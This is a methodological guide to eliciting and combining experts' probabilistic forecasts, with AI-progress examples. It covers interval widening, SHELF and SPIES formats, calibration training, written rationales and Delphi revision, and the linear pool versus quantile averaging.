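> new distance from best guess = old distance × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose an expert gives a low of 20, a best guess of 40 and a high of 70, and is 60% confident that the true value lies between the low and the high. To get a 90% interval, the distance on each side of her best guess is multiplied by 90/60 = 1.5. The distance below grows from 20 points to 30, and the distance above from 30 to 45, so the interval runs from 10 to 85.

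Linear stretching is only correct if her probability is spread evenly along each side of the best guess, out to the new limits. Most people think values near the edges are less likely than values near the middle. If her beliefs follow half a bell curve on each side, the range from 10 to 85 holds only 79% of her probability. The right factor is then about 1.95, which gives an interval from 1 to 99. Linear stretching therefore tends to produce intervals that are too narrow, which the format is meant to prevent.

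The stretch can also give impossible values for bounded quantities. If an expert gives a low of 5%, a best guess of 20% and a high of 60%, with 50% confidence in that range, the stretched 90% interval runs from −7% to 92%. Stretching in log-odds, the scale from the previous section, gives 1.5% to 86%.

Linear stretching works at least as badly for skewed quantities. Suppose she forecasts the length of software task that AI systems will be able to complete, and answers 2, 5 and 20 hours, again with 50% confidence. Stretching linearly gives −0.4 to 32 hours, and the lower limit is impossible. A logarithmic scale suits this quantity better, because her high is four times her best guess and her best guess is two and a half times her low. Stretching on that scale gives about 1 to 61 hours, so the upper limit is nearly twice the linear one.

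When an expert claims to be 100% sure, the conversion narrows her interval by multiplying its width by 0.9. The organiser should show every expert the converted interval and let her change it.

### Bisection and the roulette grid

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a set of templates and software for workshops in which a facilitator works with a small group of experts. Each expert makes her own judgements in private before the group discusses them. SHELF includes several methods for eliciting these judgements, two of which work well for someone who finds percentiles confusing.

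One method is to find the quartiles by bisection, so that the only probability the expert has to judge is an even chance. She first gives the lowest and highest plausible scores, say 10 and 90. She then picks the score that divides this range into two equally likely parts, say 45, which is her median. She divides the lower and upper parts in the same way, say at 33 and 60, to get her 25th and 75th percentiles.

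The other is the roulette grid. The facilitator divides the plausible range into bins and gives the expert 20 chips, each worth 5%, to distribute among them:

| Score | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 70–80 | 80–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

Her 5th percentile is 20 and her 95th is 80. The running total reaches 50% halfway through the fourth bin, so her median is 45. She can see the shape of her forecast as she builds it and move a chip if it looks wrong.

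Both methods depend heavily on the first two numbers. Choosing 10 and 90 rules out a score of 95 before she places any chips, and people set such limits too narrowly. The grid is also coarse, since one chip is the smallest probability she can express. With bisection, she makes no direct judgement about anything beyond the quartiles.

### Probabilities for fixed ranges

The organiser can avoid the problem of narrow limits by dividing up the whole scale in advance. The expert then gives a probability for every range, and the probabilities have to add up to 100%. The expert with the chips might answer:

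| Score | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 35% | 35% | 20% | 5% |

Her 90% interval is again 20 to 80, although she wasn't asked for one. Haran tested this format, called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates), in a doctoral dissertation. In the first experiment, the same people gave estimates using SPIES, 90% intervals, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The intervals Haran derived from SPIES contained the true value significantly more often than those from either other method. SPIES also did better in a second experiment, which varied the number of ranges and how much of the scale they covered.

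A plausible reason is that the expert has to assign a probability to "80–100", whereas someone choosing a 95th percentile may never think about a score of 90. People may also put some probability in every box they see. In that case, some of the extra width comes from the organiser's choice of boxes, and an expert shown only ranges between 30 and 60 would look far more certain.

Ferretti and colleagues got much less out of a similar format. Students who gave probabilities for fixed values missed only slightly less often than the others (p = 0.07). The researchers think this is because the values came from dividing up each student's own range, which was already too narrow. They recommend that organisers set the limits, although experts may treat those limits as a hint. Setting limits is easy for a benchmark score, but for something like private investment in AI, the top range has to be open-ended.

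Fixed ranges don't eliminate overconfidence, even when someone else sets the limits. In all three of Soll and colleagues' experiments, people using SPIES still concentrated their probability too much.

*More-Or-Less Elicitation* presents a method in which the expert makes a series of choices on a computer instead of estimating values directly. The computer then works out the range of values consistent with her choices. In four experiments comparing it with eight formats that ask for values, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses. One of the tasks was a forecast. However, the method needs special software and a series of choices for each quantity.

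For an online panel forecasting benchmark scores, fixed ranges are probably best, since they need only a form. If a quantity has no natural limits, separate questions about each end are a good substitute. SHELF is better for a few experts and a facilitator with a day to spend.

### Which percentiles to ask for

LEAP mostly asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A 2026 survey of economists on AI used the 10th, 50th and 90th, and Cooke's method uses the 5th, 50th and 95th. People are better calibrated on some intervals than others. Budescu and Du found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. An organiser who asks only for quartiles may therefore see little overconfidence, or even underconfidence, and wrongly conclude that the same experts would give good 95th percentiles.

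Wider intervals, such as 90% rather than 50% intervals, also make overconfidence easier to detect. Suppose an expert's intervals are always half as wide as they should be, and that errors follow a bell curve. Over 20 questions, about 8 outcomes will fall outside her 90% intervals, compared with 2 for a calibrated expert. About 15 will fall outside her 50% intervals, compared with 10 for a calibrated expert, a difference that is much harder to distinguish from chance.

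The 5th and 95th percentiles are the best choice if the decision depends on unlikely outcomes, although they are harder to judge. If the experts have time, the quartiles are worth adding because they show whether each expert's probability is concentrated near the median or spread across the interval.

### From three points to a curve

Three percentiles are enough for a chart, but many calculations need a complete distribution. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, such as the number of attackers and their success rate. The researchers fit a curve to each estimate, then draw thousands of random values from the curves to get a distribution of total damage.

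Fitting means choosing a family of curves and adjusting the curve until it passes through the expert's points, or as close to them as possible. The choice of family makes little difference in the middle of the distribution but a large difference in the tails. The table shows three kinds of curve fitted to LEAP's quartiles for private AI investment in 2030 ($175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion), treated here as one expert's forecast. Each kind is fitted separately below and above the median and passes exactly through all three points.

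| Curve | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $53 billion | $601 billion | $743 billion |
| Lognormal (normal on a log scale) | $99 billion | $743 billion | $1,149 billion |
| Student's *t* on a log scale, 3 degrees of freedom | $77 billion | $979 billion | $3,354 billion |

The 99th percentile is 4.5 times higher on the last curve than on the first, and the expert's answer gives no reason to prefer either. The normal curve also allows negative investment, with a 1st percentile of about −$33 billion, which rules it out for the lower tail but doesn't settle the choice between the other two. More flexible families can match almost any set of percentiles exactly, but they can't add information about the tails that the expert didn't give.

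The question should also explain whether the middle number is the mode or the median, because "best guess" could mean either. Murray and colleagues ask for the mode, or most likely value, while LEAP asks for the median. If the investment forecast is roughly lognormal, the mode is about $180 billion, $80 billion below the median, so an expert who confuses the two will shift the whole distribution.

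The best safeguard is to show the expert what the curve implies. The organiser can say, "This gives a 5% chance of more than $743 billion. Is that about right?" If she thinks it should be 2% or 10%, the organiser can refit the curve. When most of the expected damage in a risk estimate comes from the tail, reporting the results for two or three curves is better than picking one.

### Checks before the expert finishes

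The quickest check is to compare the interval with a bet of known odds. The organiser asks the expert which of two imaginary bets she prefers. One pays $100 if the benchmark score is within her 90% interval of 20 to 80, and the other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 90 red balls and 10 white ones. If she prefers the bag, she thinks her interval has less than a 90% chance of containing the score, and she should widen it until she no longer cares which bet she gets. If she prefers to bet on the interval, it is too wide. The prize is the same in both bets, so it doesn't matter whether she likes to gamble.

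The organiser can also check the range by asking the expert to imagine an outcome outside it. If her 95th percentile is 80, the organiser asks her to suppose that it is next January and the score is 88, and to explain how that happened. Perhaps a lab found a new training method, or somebody leaked the test problems. If a good explanation comes to mind easily, 80 is probably too low. She should then do the same for a score below her range, such as 12.

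Ferretti and colleagues tested versions of both. Some students considered bets in which they would lose €100 if the true value was beyond one of their limits and win €1 if it wasn't. Such a bet pays on average only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 101, and someone who hates losing money might refuse it anyway. Other students considered whether they could explain a true value beyond their limits, and moved the limits if they found an explanation. They revised their ranges significantly more often than the students who considered bets. But the two groups together changed only about a third of their answers, and the share of misses hardly fell.

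Bets were more useful for correcting the middle of the distribution. The students could also bet on whether the true value was above or below their stated median. In about half of all cases they preferred one side, so the number wasn't really their median. Among students who had given percentiles, 59% of the resulting changes moved the median towards the true value and 32% moved it away. Those who had given probabilities for fixed values moved away from the true value as often as towards it.

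An organiser can also have one expert produce the range and another estimate how likely it is to contain the outcome. The second expert has no stake in the range and may find it easier to see what it leaves out.

### How much training helps

Practice works best when people find out quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters state probabilities every day and see the result the next day. Lichtenstein and colleagues found some evidence that they aren't overconfident even when they give ranges for quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature. It was unclear whether the reason was experience, training, special instructions or the quantities themselves. Their review also found a few studies in which practice made people in other fields somewhat better calibrated.

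Training doesn't need to take long. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put people through 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with feedback after every session, and almost all the improvement had appeared by the second session. But these people were estimating the probability that their answers were right, and getting better at that may not carry over to intervals. When intelligence analysts took a calibration course, their intervals started out overconfident and became better calibrated. On questions with two possible answers, the same analysts started out underconfident and became more so. Those who improved on one task weren't especially likely to improve on the other. The analysts seem to have learned to be less confident in general, without getting better at telling when they were right. That is still useful for an expert whose intervals are too narrow, but it would make a well-calibrated expert's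 intervals too wide.

AI experts can't count on their ordinary work to teach them to make their intervals wide enough. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a lot of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but the feedback people get in life is usually late, patchy and biased.

Widening everyone's intervals by a fixed factor is hard to defend as a substitute for training. Soll and Klayman found that the amount of overconfidence varied a lot with the subject and the format, and between men and women. In their extreme case, intervals were 40% of the right width, which would require a factor of 2.5. On a 100-point scale, that factor would stretch an interval from 20 to 80 to a width of 150 points. A reader commenting on the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) argued that no mathematical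 correction will work consistently and that psychological methods are more promising. A correction is easier to defend if the organiser has measured the individual expert's coverage on test questions.

A practice round takes little enough effort to include in any case. The organiser of a benchmark panel could collect 90% intervals for 20 older results that the experts are unlikely to remember, then show them the answers immediately. If nine results fall outside an expert's intervals when she expected two to, she has a good reason to widen her intervals before the real questions start. The organiser shouldn't use the same 20 questions to score her later, because she will have seen the answers.

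## Collecting written reasons and letting experts revise

Once an expert has settled on an interval, the organiser should ask for her reasons, then let her revise the interval after reading the other experts' reasons.

### What a useful rationale contains

A good rationale lets a reader work out roughly what the interval should be and what news should change it. It needs a base rate or trend, a mechanism that would keep the trend going, an explanation of how the outcome could fall above or below the interval, and the evidence that would make the expert revise.

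The table gives two invented rationales for the same forecast of a benchmark score, with a 5th percentile of 20, a median of 45 and a 95th percentile of 80. The best score so far is 17.

| | Weak rationale | Strong rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate or trend | AI is improving incredibly fast. | On six similar benchmarks, the best score rose by 6, 15, 24, 32, 41 and 58 points in the year after it reached about 17. The median gain is 28, which gives 45. |
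| Mechanism | The labs are spending billions. | Labs now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and most of these problems are of that kind. |
| Above 80 | There could always be a breakthrough. | A lab trains on exactly this type of problem, or somebody leaks the answers. |
| Below 20 | Progress could also stall. | Labs move on to a newer benchmark, and nobody tests the best models on this one. |
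| What would change it | I'd update on new information. | If a model passes 40 by April, my median goes up to 60. If none has passed 22, it goes down to 30. |

The weak rationale would fit an interval from 30 to 50 just as well. The strong one is specific enough for a colleague to find a mistake in it. Adding the six gains to 17 gives scores from 23 to 75. If the new benchmark is like the other six, its score has a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of falling outside that range. The expert extended the range by only 3 points at the bottom and 5 at the top, which is unlikely to reduce that chance to 10%, so her interval is probably too narrow.

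In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains how he forecast the percentage of American ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2027 and 2030. The institute gave a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. Mayland noticed that this counted only Waymo, so he considered whether Tesla, Uber and others would publish comparable data. He then looked at how quickly other technologies had spread and settled on a doubling every year, which gave him medians of 2.2% for 2027 (0.27% × 2³) and 17.3% for 2030 (0.27% × 2⁶).

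Next he imagined that his forecast had turned out to be wrong, and asked why. It might be too low if regulators are relaxed and Tesla can suddenly turn its existing cars into robotaxis, or too high if an accident causes a backlash. He pointed out that one flat year makes a big difference to exponential growth, and here it would halve the 2030 figure to about 8.6%.

Mayland's 2030 forecast of 17.3% is close to the experts' median of 20%, but they expected much faster growth at first, followed by a slowdown. Their median for 2027 was 7.3%. Reaching that from 0.27% in three years requires tripling every year, while going from 7.3% to 20% by 2030 requires growth of only about 40% a year. Mayland suspects that the experts gave too little weight to regulation and physical obstacles.

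### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Reasons can also improve the forecasts if experts see one another's and have a chance to revise. IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a procedure for doing this. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert researches the question alone, then privately gives a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and her reasons.
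2. The organiser shows everyone all the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. The experts discuss why they differ, and consider reasons why the opposite of what they expect might happen.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
5. The organiser combines the second estimates with a mathematical rule.

Delphi follows a similar cycle, but its members never meet. According to *BARD* (2020), which presents a technique for group reasoning, few Delphi studies go beyond two or three rounds. BARD uses a "real-time" version in which people contribute when it suits them instead of waiting for a round to close. This is quicker, but BARD's designers accept some risk of bias. Anonymity matters in both procedures because a junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous professor, and the professor may not want to be seen changing his mind.

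The exchange is most useful when experts know different things. Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Mayland thought some of the others might never have seen it. The survey would show it to them only if it had a second round, where they could read the statement and decide for themselves whether Hassabis was exaggerating.

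At the end of a SHELF workshop, the group has to agree on one distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion. The experts have to argue about the distribution's shape, and the result can go directly into a risk model.

An agreed distribution can hide an important disagreement, though. If one expert's interval is 20 to 40 and another's is 60 to 80, the group might settle on 20 to 80, even though neither expects 50. A persuasive member can also pull everyone towards her view. With IDEA, the organiser keeps every individual forecast and can recombine them under another rule. SHELF is a reasonable choice for six experts and a risk model that needs a single input, but a group of 339 is too large to negotiate a distribution.

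Large panels also produce more text than their members can read. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, studied how group size and diversity of opinion affect how much information members have to handle. LEAP's written reasons average 92 words. At that length, a group of 12 produces about 1,100 words per question, which takes a few minutes to read, while all 339 experts would produce about 31,000, which takes two hours. An organiser with a panel that size has to split it into groups or summarise the arguments.

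### Whether a second round helps

Delphi has a fairly good record against averaging people's first answers. Collins reports in *Improving deliberation* that Delphi groups did better in 12 of the 14 studies in a review by Rowe and Wright. *BARD* cites an earlier review by the same researchers, in which Delphi also generally beat groups that talked freely. That review covered short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2040. Rowe and Wright (1996) also complained that the evidence on Delphi was conflicting because researchers hadn't analysed the precise conditions under which they ran it.

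It is less clear that the feedback has to include reasons. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or of arguments. Either kind was therefore better than none, but this doesn't show that arguments are better than statistics. In a real Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts summary statistics with rationales and others only rationales. They measured drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement, but not accuracy.

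I would be wrong to conclude from this that reasons are useless.

An expert who said 25 and sees a group median of 45 learns that most people disagree with her, but not whether they know something she doesn't. Sending the others' written reasons along with the median takes little effort, and only the reasons give her grounds for deciding whether to revise her forecast.

Second-round answers usually end up closer together, which is easy to mistake for improvement. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call changes of opinion "virtuous" when they are for the better. In an invented example where the changes aren't virtuous, five experts forecast a quantity that turns out to be 62. Each moves their median halfway towards the group's average of 45. They also feel more certain because their colleagues now agree with them, so they narrow their intervals.

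| Expert | First median | First 90% interval | Second median | Second 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5–45 | 35 | 20–50 |
| B | 35 | 15–55 | 40 | 25–55 |
| C | 45 | 25–65 | 45 | 30–60 |
| D | 55 | 35–75 | 50 | 35–65 |
| E | 65 | 45–85 | 55 | 40–70 |

The experts' average squared error falls 31%, from 489 to 339, although nobody has learned anything about the benchmark. The average squared error is the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the medians. The group's mean is still 45, so its squared error stays at 17² = 289, while the variance falls from 200 to 50. But only two intervals now contain the outcome, down from three. An organiser should therefore check whether the group's combined forecast improved and whether coverage rose, rather than rely on the average individual error.

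Evidence from real groups is mixed. Hanea and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which people who changed their second estimate often became more accurate, more informative or both. But when Hanea and colleagues gave more weight to people who had changed their estimates more, the results were inconsistent. On one data set, the method ranked first on one measure of accuracy and among the worst on every other. These estimates were also probabilities of events, not intervals for quantities. FRI has run a large experiment on team discussion with quantile forecasts that could fill this gap, but by June 2026 it had published only the study plan.

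### Whether good reasons predict good forecasts

If better reasons came with better forecasts, an organiser could judge new experts by their writing on the first day. Researchers have looked for this link in past forecasts with known outcomes. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in a data set and found that the best wrote longer justifications in more complex language. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that using the text improved the crowd's forecasts, except in the last quarter of the time a question was open.

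Hanea and colleagues tested whether reasons could replace a track record as a basis for weighting people's estimates. At a two-day workshop in the Netherlands in 2019, participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers in psychology and behavioural research, estimated the probability that each of 25 published findings would replicate. Other teams had already tried to replicate all 25. Analysts coded the participants' comments and counted the distinct reasons. The researchers then compared 21 ways of combining the estimates, including some that weighted participants by the number and variety of their reasons, the length of their comments, whether they changed their minds, or their quiz scores.

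People who gave more distinct reasons were more accurate on average, yet weighting by reasons produced mediocre results. On the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0), the reasoning weights did badly compared with the other methods, though the differences were small, with all methods scoring between 0.11 and 0.15. Hanea and colleagues suggest that participants may not have written down everything they said because they were talking face to face. That is plausible, and it would also apply to any workshop where people mainly talk and typing is secondary. With 25 findings and one group of people, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from better-recorded reasons.

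*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more encouraging test, using 55,463 forecasts with rationales from a geopolitical tournament that American intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as using past data, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. A statistical model then combined these ratings into one score. The score's correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For forecasters with at least ten rationales, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.51.

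A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so one rationale is very weak evidence of how accurate one forecast will be. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because even an excellent forecaster is often unlucky on a single question. Accuracy rose steeply across the lowest third of scores and then hardly changed, so the score was much better for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. An organiser could use such a score to decide which experts to ask for a better explanation, but shouldn't use it to choose the best expert.

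Past accuracy, where it was available, predicted a person's later accuracy better than the rationale score did. In a comparison across seasons, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.55. The rationale score is still attractive for a new panel, which has no past accuracy to use. But the 0.55 correlation comes from averaging several rationales per person, and the model learned its weights from mostly geopolitical questions. AI researchers may show good judgement in other ways.

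Human readers' ratings of the same tournament's rationales had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. Readers preferred long rationales (their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also paid almost no attention to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast after the researchers allowed for the other patterns.

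Karvetski and colleagues then applied the same model, without retraining, to 42,809 rationales for quantile forecasts that resolved in summer 2025. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. This time human readers, who rated how helpful each rationale was, did slightly better on single forecasts (0.19) but worse on forecasters (0.33). So people aren't always bad judges of reasons, and how well they judge may depend on what the organiser asks them to rate.

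The study also shows that experts tend to leave out past cases and data unless someone asks for them. In the older tournament, 77% of rationales discussed causes, but only 19% used past cases or data. So few people broke a question into parts they could estimate separately that the researchers had to drop that pattern from the analysis. Adding a separate box for the base rate to the form would be an easy way to prompt experts for past cases.

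### What rationales have added to AI forecasts

LEAP's participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three surveys. Members of the public wrote most of these words, and experts wrote about 460,000. The experts' rationales averaged 92 words, and only 8% were longer than 200 words, compared with 23% of the superforecasters'. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question including the writing, which is enough time to describe a trend and a reason to doubt it but not to build a model.

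Murphy and colleagues use the rationales to work out why experts disagree. People and language models also grade the rationales, and the best ones in each survey win prizes. FRI keeps the grading criteria secret so that participants can't write to please the judges. This makes sense, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the judges reward length, as the human raters in the geopolitical tournament did.

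LEAP isn't a Delphi study, because participants don't revise their answers immediately after reading one another's reasons. From the panel's second year onwards, FRI plans to repeat earlier questions, but by then any changes in the answers will reflect a year of news as well as other people's arguments.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a more direct test of whether arguments change minds about AI. It ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for predicting other people's forecasts. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause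 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, with the widest gap between the groups on AI.

Some participants blamed the format when they discussed the results online. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. He often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten most of his reasoning. He also found other people's notes hasty and hard to read. Another wanted to set up calls, because he had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which would have left fewer people to argue with. These are a few people's impressions, but a faster exchange in smaller groups would address most of the problems they describe.

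A better format might not have been enough. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they weren't mainly disagreeing about the next few years. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 1% chance also needs strong evidence to reach 6%. Her odds have to go from 1 to 99 to 6 to 94, which takes evidence about 6.3 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, and an argument she has already heard and discounted won't provide that. In a later FRI project, sceptics and worried experts spent longer on AI risk, and the blogger Scott Alexander reported that after 80 hours the sceptics had moved from 0.1% to 0.12%.

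### Reasons that mislead or can't be used

An expert may choose a number by instinct and then look for reasons to support it. This is rarely clear from the text alone. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, nearly every rationale fitted its forecast at least partly, as one would expect whether the reasons came before or after the number. It helps to ask for the base rate and for a description of how the outcome could land at each end of the range before asking for any percentiles.

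An organiser can also change one of the facts and see whether the forecast moves. The revised baseline for AI-assisted work hours allows this test. If an expert who wrote that the share would grow ninefold doesn't want to change her answer after seeing the new baseline, the growth rate probably wasn't her real reason. Even so, a reason invented after the forecast can be true, and colleagues can check it.

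In herding, people move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's, which is the opposite of what happened in the XPT. The second round then contains less information than the first. Private second estimates reduce the pressure to conform, and organisers can show the reasons before the numbers. They should also keep the first-round answers. Hanea and colleagues found that the plain median was consistently among the worst methods on at least one measure in their comparison. They think outliers may carry useful information, particularly when someone has heard the group's arguments and still keeps their estimate.

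A chatbot can write a base rate, a mechanism and two surprising scenarios in seconds, so a polished rationale no longer shows that the expert has thought about the question. Prizes for good rationales make using a chatbot more tempting. If twenty experts ask the same chatbot, they may all start from the same base rate, which would be herding even though they never saw one another's answers. A ban would be hard to enforce, and chatbots are useful for finding data. It is more practical to collect the expert's own interval first, ask her to name her sources, and follow up with a question such as "What would your median be if that figure were twice as high?"

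Good reasons are also wasted if nobody outside the panel can use them. In March 2024, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, published a forecast about the origins of Covid-19. The company reported that the forecasters had used base rates and scientific evidence but didn't specify which, so readers couldn't check the reasoning or update the forecast later.

Mayland's ride-hailing forecast is much easier to reuse because he gave a starting figure and a growth rate. He expects the share of autonomous trips to double every year, which implies about 1.1% in late 2026. If the real figure is 1.5%, a reader who still believes in yearly doubling can update the 2030 forecast to 1.5% × 2⁴ = 24% without asking him.

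## Combining the intervals when all experts count equally

The organiser of a twelve-expert panel receives twelve intervals but usually has to give a risk model or a minister just one. If nobody has scored the experts, the organiser has no obvious reason to trust one more than another, so counting them equally is a natural start. The organiser must still choose what to average, and in the example below this choice changes the probability of a high outcome from 42% to 7%.

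### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

Suppose two experts, A and B, forecast the percentage of American work hours that AI will assist in some future year. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 points, but A's has a mean of 10 and B's a mean of 20. A's 90% interval runs from 6.7 to 13.3 and B's from 16.7 to 23.3, so the intervals don't overlap.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each value. If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is expert *i*'s probability that the outcome will be *x* or lower, the pool of *n* experts is:

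> *F*(*x*) = [*F*₁(*x*) + *F*₂(*x*) + … + *F*ₙ(*x*)] ÷ *n*

The pool's 5th percentile is the value at which this average reaches 5%. B gives almost no chance to anything below 10, so the average reaches 5% where A's probability reaches 10%, at 7.4. Similarly, the 95th percentile is 22.6, the value that B gives a 10% chance of exceeding. The linear pool's 90% interval therefore runs from 7.4 to 22.6, and its standard deviation is 5.4.

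Quantile averaging takes the mean of the experts' values at each probability. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is expert *i*'s quantile for probability *p*:

> *Q*(*p*) = [*Q*₁(*p*) + *Q*₂(*p*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*p*)] ÷ *n*

The 5th percentile is now 11.7, halfway between 6.7 and 16.7, and the 95th is 18.3, halfway between 13.3 and 23.3. The result is a bell curve with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2.

Both pools have a mean of 15, but the linear pool gives a probability of about 7% to an outcome between 13 and 17, as does each expert, while quantile averaging gives 68%. The linear pool has two peaks, one for each expert. Quantile averaging produces a single peak between them, where neither expert expects the outcome to be.

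Quantile averaging is less work than a linear pool if the experts have given percentiles. For a linear pool, the organiser needs every expert's probability at the same values, so they must first fit a curve to each expert's answers. If the experts have given probabilities for fixed ranges, the linear pool is easier, because the organiser only has to average the probabilities for each range.

### Which outcomes suit which pool

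| Outcome | In the linear pool's 90% interval? | In the quantile average's? | Which pool gave more probability to values near the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | no | linear pool, 11 times as much |
| 15 | yes | yes | quantile average, 23 times as much |
| 20 | yes | no | linear pool, 11 times as much |

If the outcome is 10 or 20, one of the experts was right, and anyone who planned with the quantile average will be poorly prepared. Quantile averaging gives a much better forecast than either expert if the outcome is 15, because both experts were badly wrong.

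Quantile averaging does better than the linear pool when the outcome is between about 12 and 18, a range to which each expert gives only about a one in six chance. Choosing it here is therefore a bet that both experts are wrong, in opposite directions and by similar amounts. That is a good bet when errors are mostly noise, as when people guess the weight of an ox, but not if A expects a law that keeps AI out of most offices and B expects no such law, because 15 is then unlikely whoever is right. The written rationales are the best evidence of which situation applies to the panel.

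The difference matters for decisions too. Suppose a ministry will pay for a retraining programme if the share is likely to exceed 18%. A thinks there is almost no chance of that, and B gives it 84%. The combined probability is 42% with the linear pool but 7% with quantile averaging, and at 7% the ministry might decide against the programme.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

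The linear pool is wide because it contains two kinds of uncertainty. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) splits exactly into two parts:

> variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

Each expert has a variance of 2² = 4, so uncertainty within experts contributes 4 to the pool's variance. Each mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 15, so disagreement between experts contributes 5² = 25. The total is 29, with 14% from uncertainty within experts and 86% from disagreement between them. The pool's standard deviation is the square root of 29, or 5.4.

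The split helps an organiser decide what to do next. Here 86% of the variance is between the experts, so A and B should compare their reasons before anyone commissions more data. If most of the variance were within each expert's forecast, A and B would already agree on the central estimate, and a discussion would probably add less than new evidence.

### Why a pool of calibrated experts is too wide

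Disagreement makes the linear pool less certain, but it also makes the pool's mean more accurate than the average expert. As in the invented Delphi example, the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance between them. For A and B that variance is 25, so the squared error of the pool's mean is 25 lower than the experts' average. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that for a large family of scoring rules, including ones that judge the whole distribution, the pool beats its members' average score by the amount of disagreement, whatever the outcome.

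Together, these two effects make a pool of calibrated experts underconfident. Suppose two experts' errors have a standard deviation of 2, as they claim, and are independent. The variance between their means will be 2 on average, so the pool's variance will average 4 + 2 = 6. But averaging two independent errors halves the expected squared error, from 4 to 2. The pool's variance is therefore three times the expected squared error of its mean.

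Krüger credits Hora (2004) with proving a version of this result for continuous quantities, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with proving one for yes-or-no events. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) also examines modified linear pools that correct the width afterwards. The organiser needs past outcomes to set the size of the correction, so this doesn't help with a new panel.

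Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that quantile averaging always gives the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance. They also tested both methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American economic forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident.

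Quantile averaging isn't perfectly calibrated either. In the example with two calibrated experts, its variance is 4 when the real squared error is 2, so its 90% intervals would contain about 98% of outcomes, compared with about 99% for the linear pool. Krüger proves that quantile averaging stays underconfident under these conditions, though less so than the linear pool.

### What happens when the experts are overconfident

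All of this assumes calibrated experts, but people's first 90% intervals usually contain far fewer than 90% of outcomes. If A and B were calibrated, each with a standard deviation of 2, and their errors were independent, their means would be at least ten points apart on only about one question in 2,500. A gap that large is strong evidence that at least one of them is too sure.

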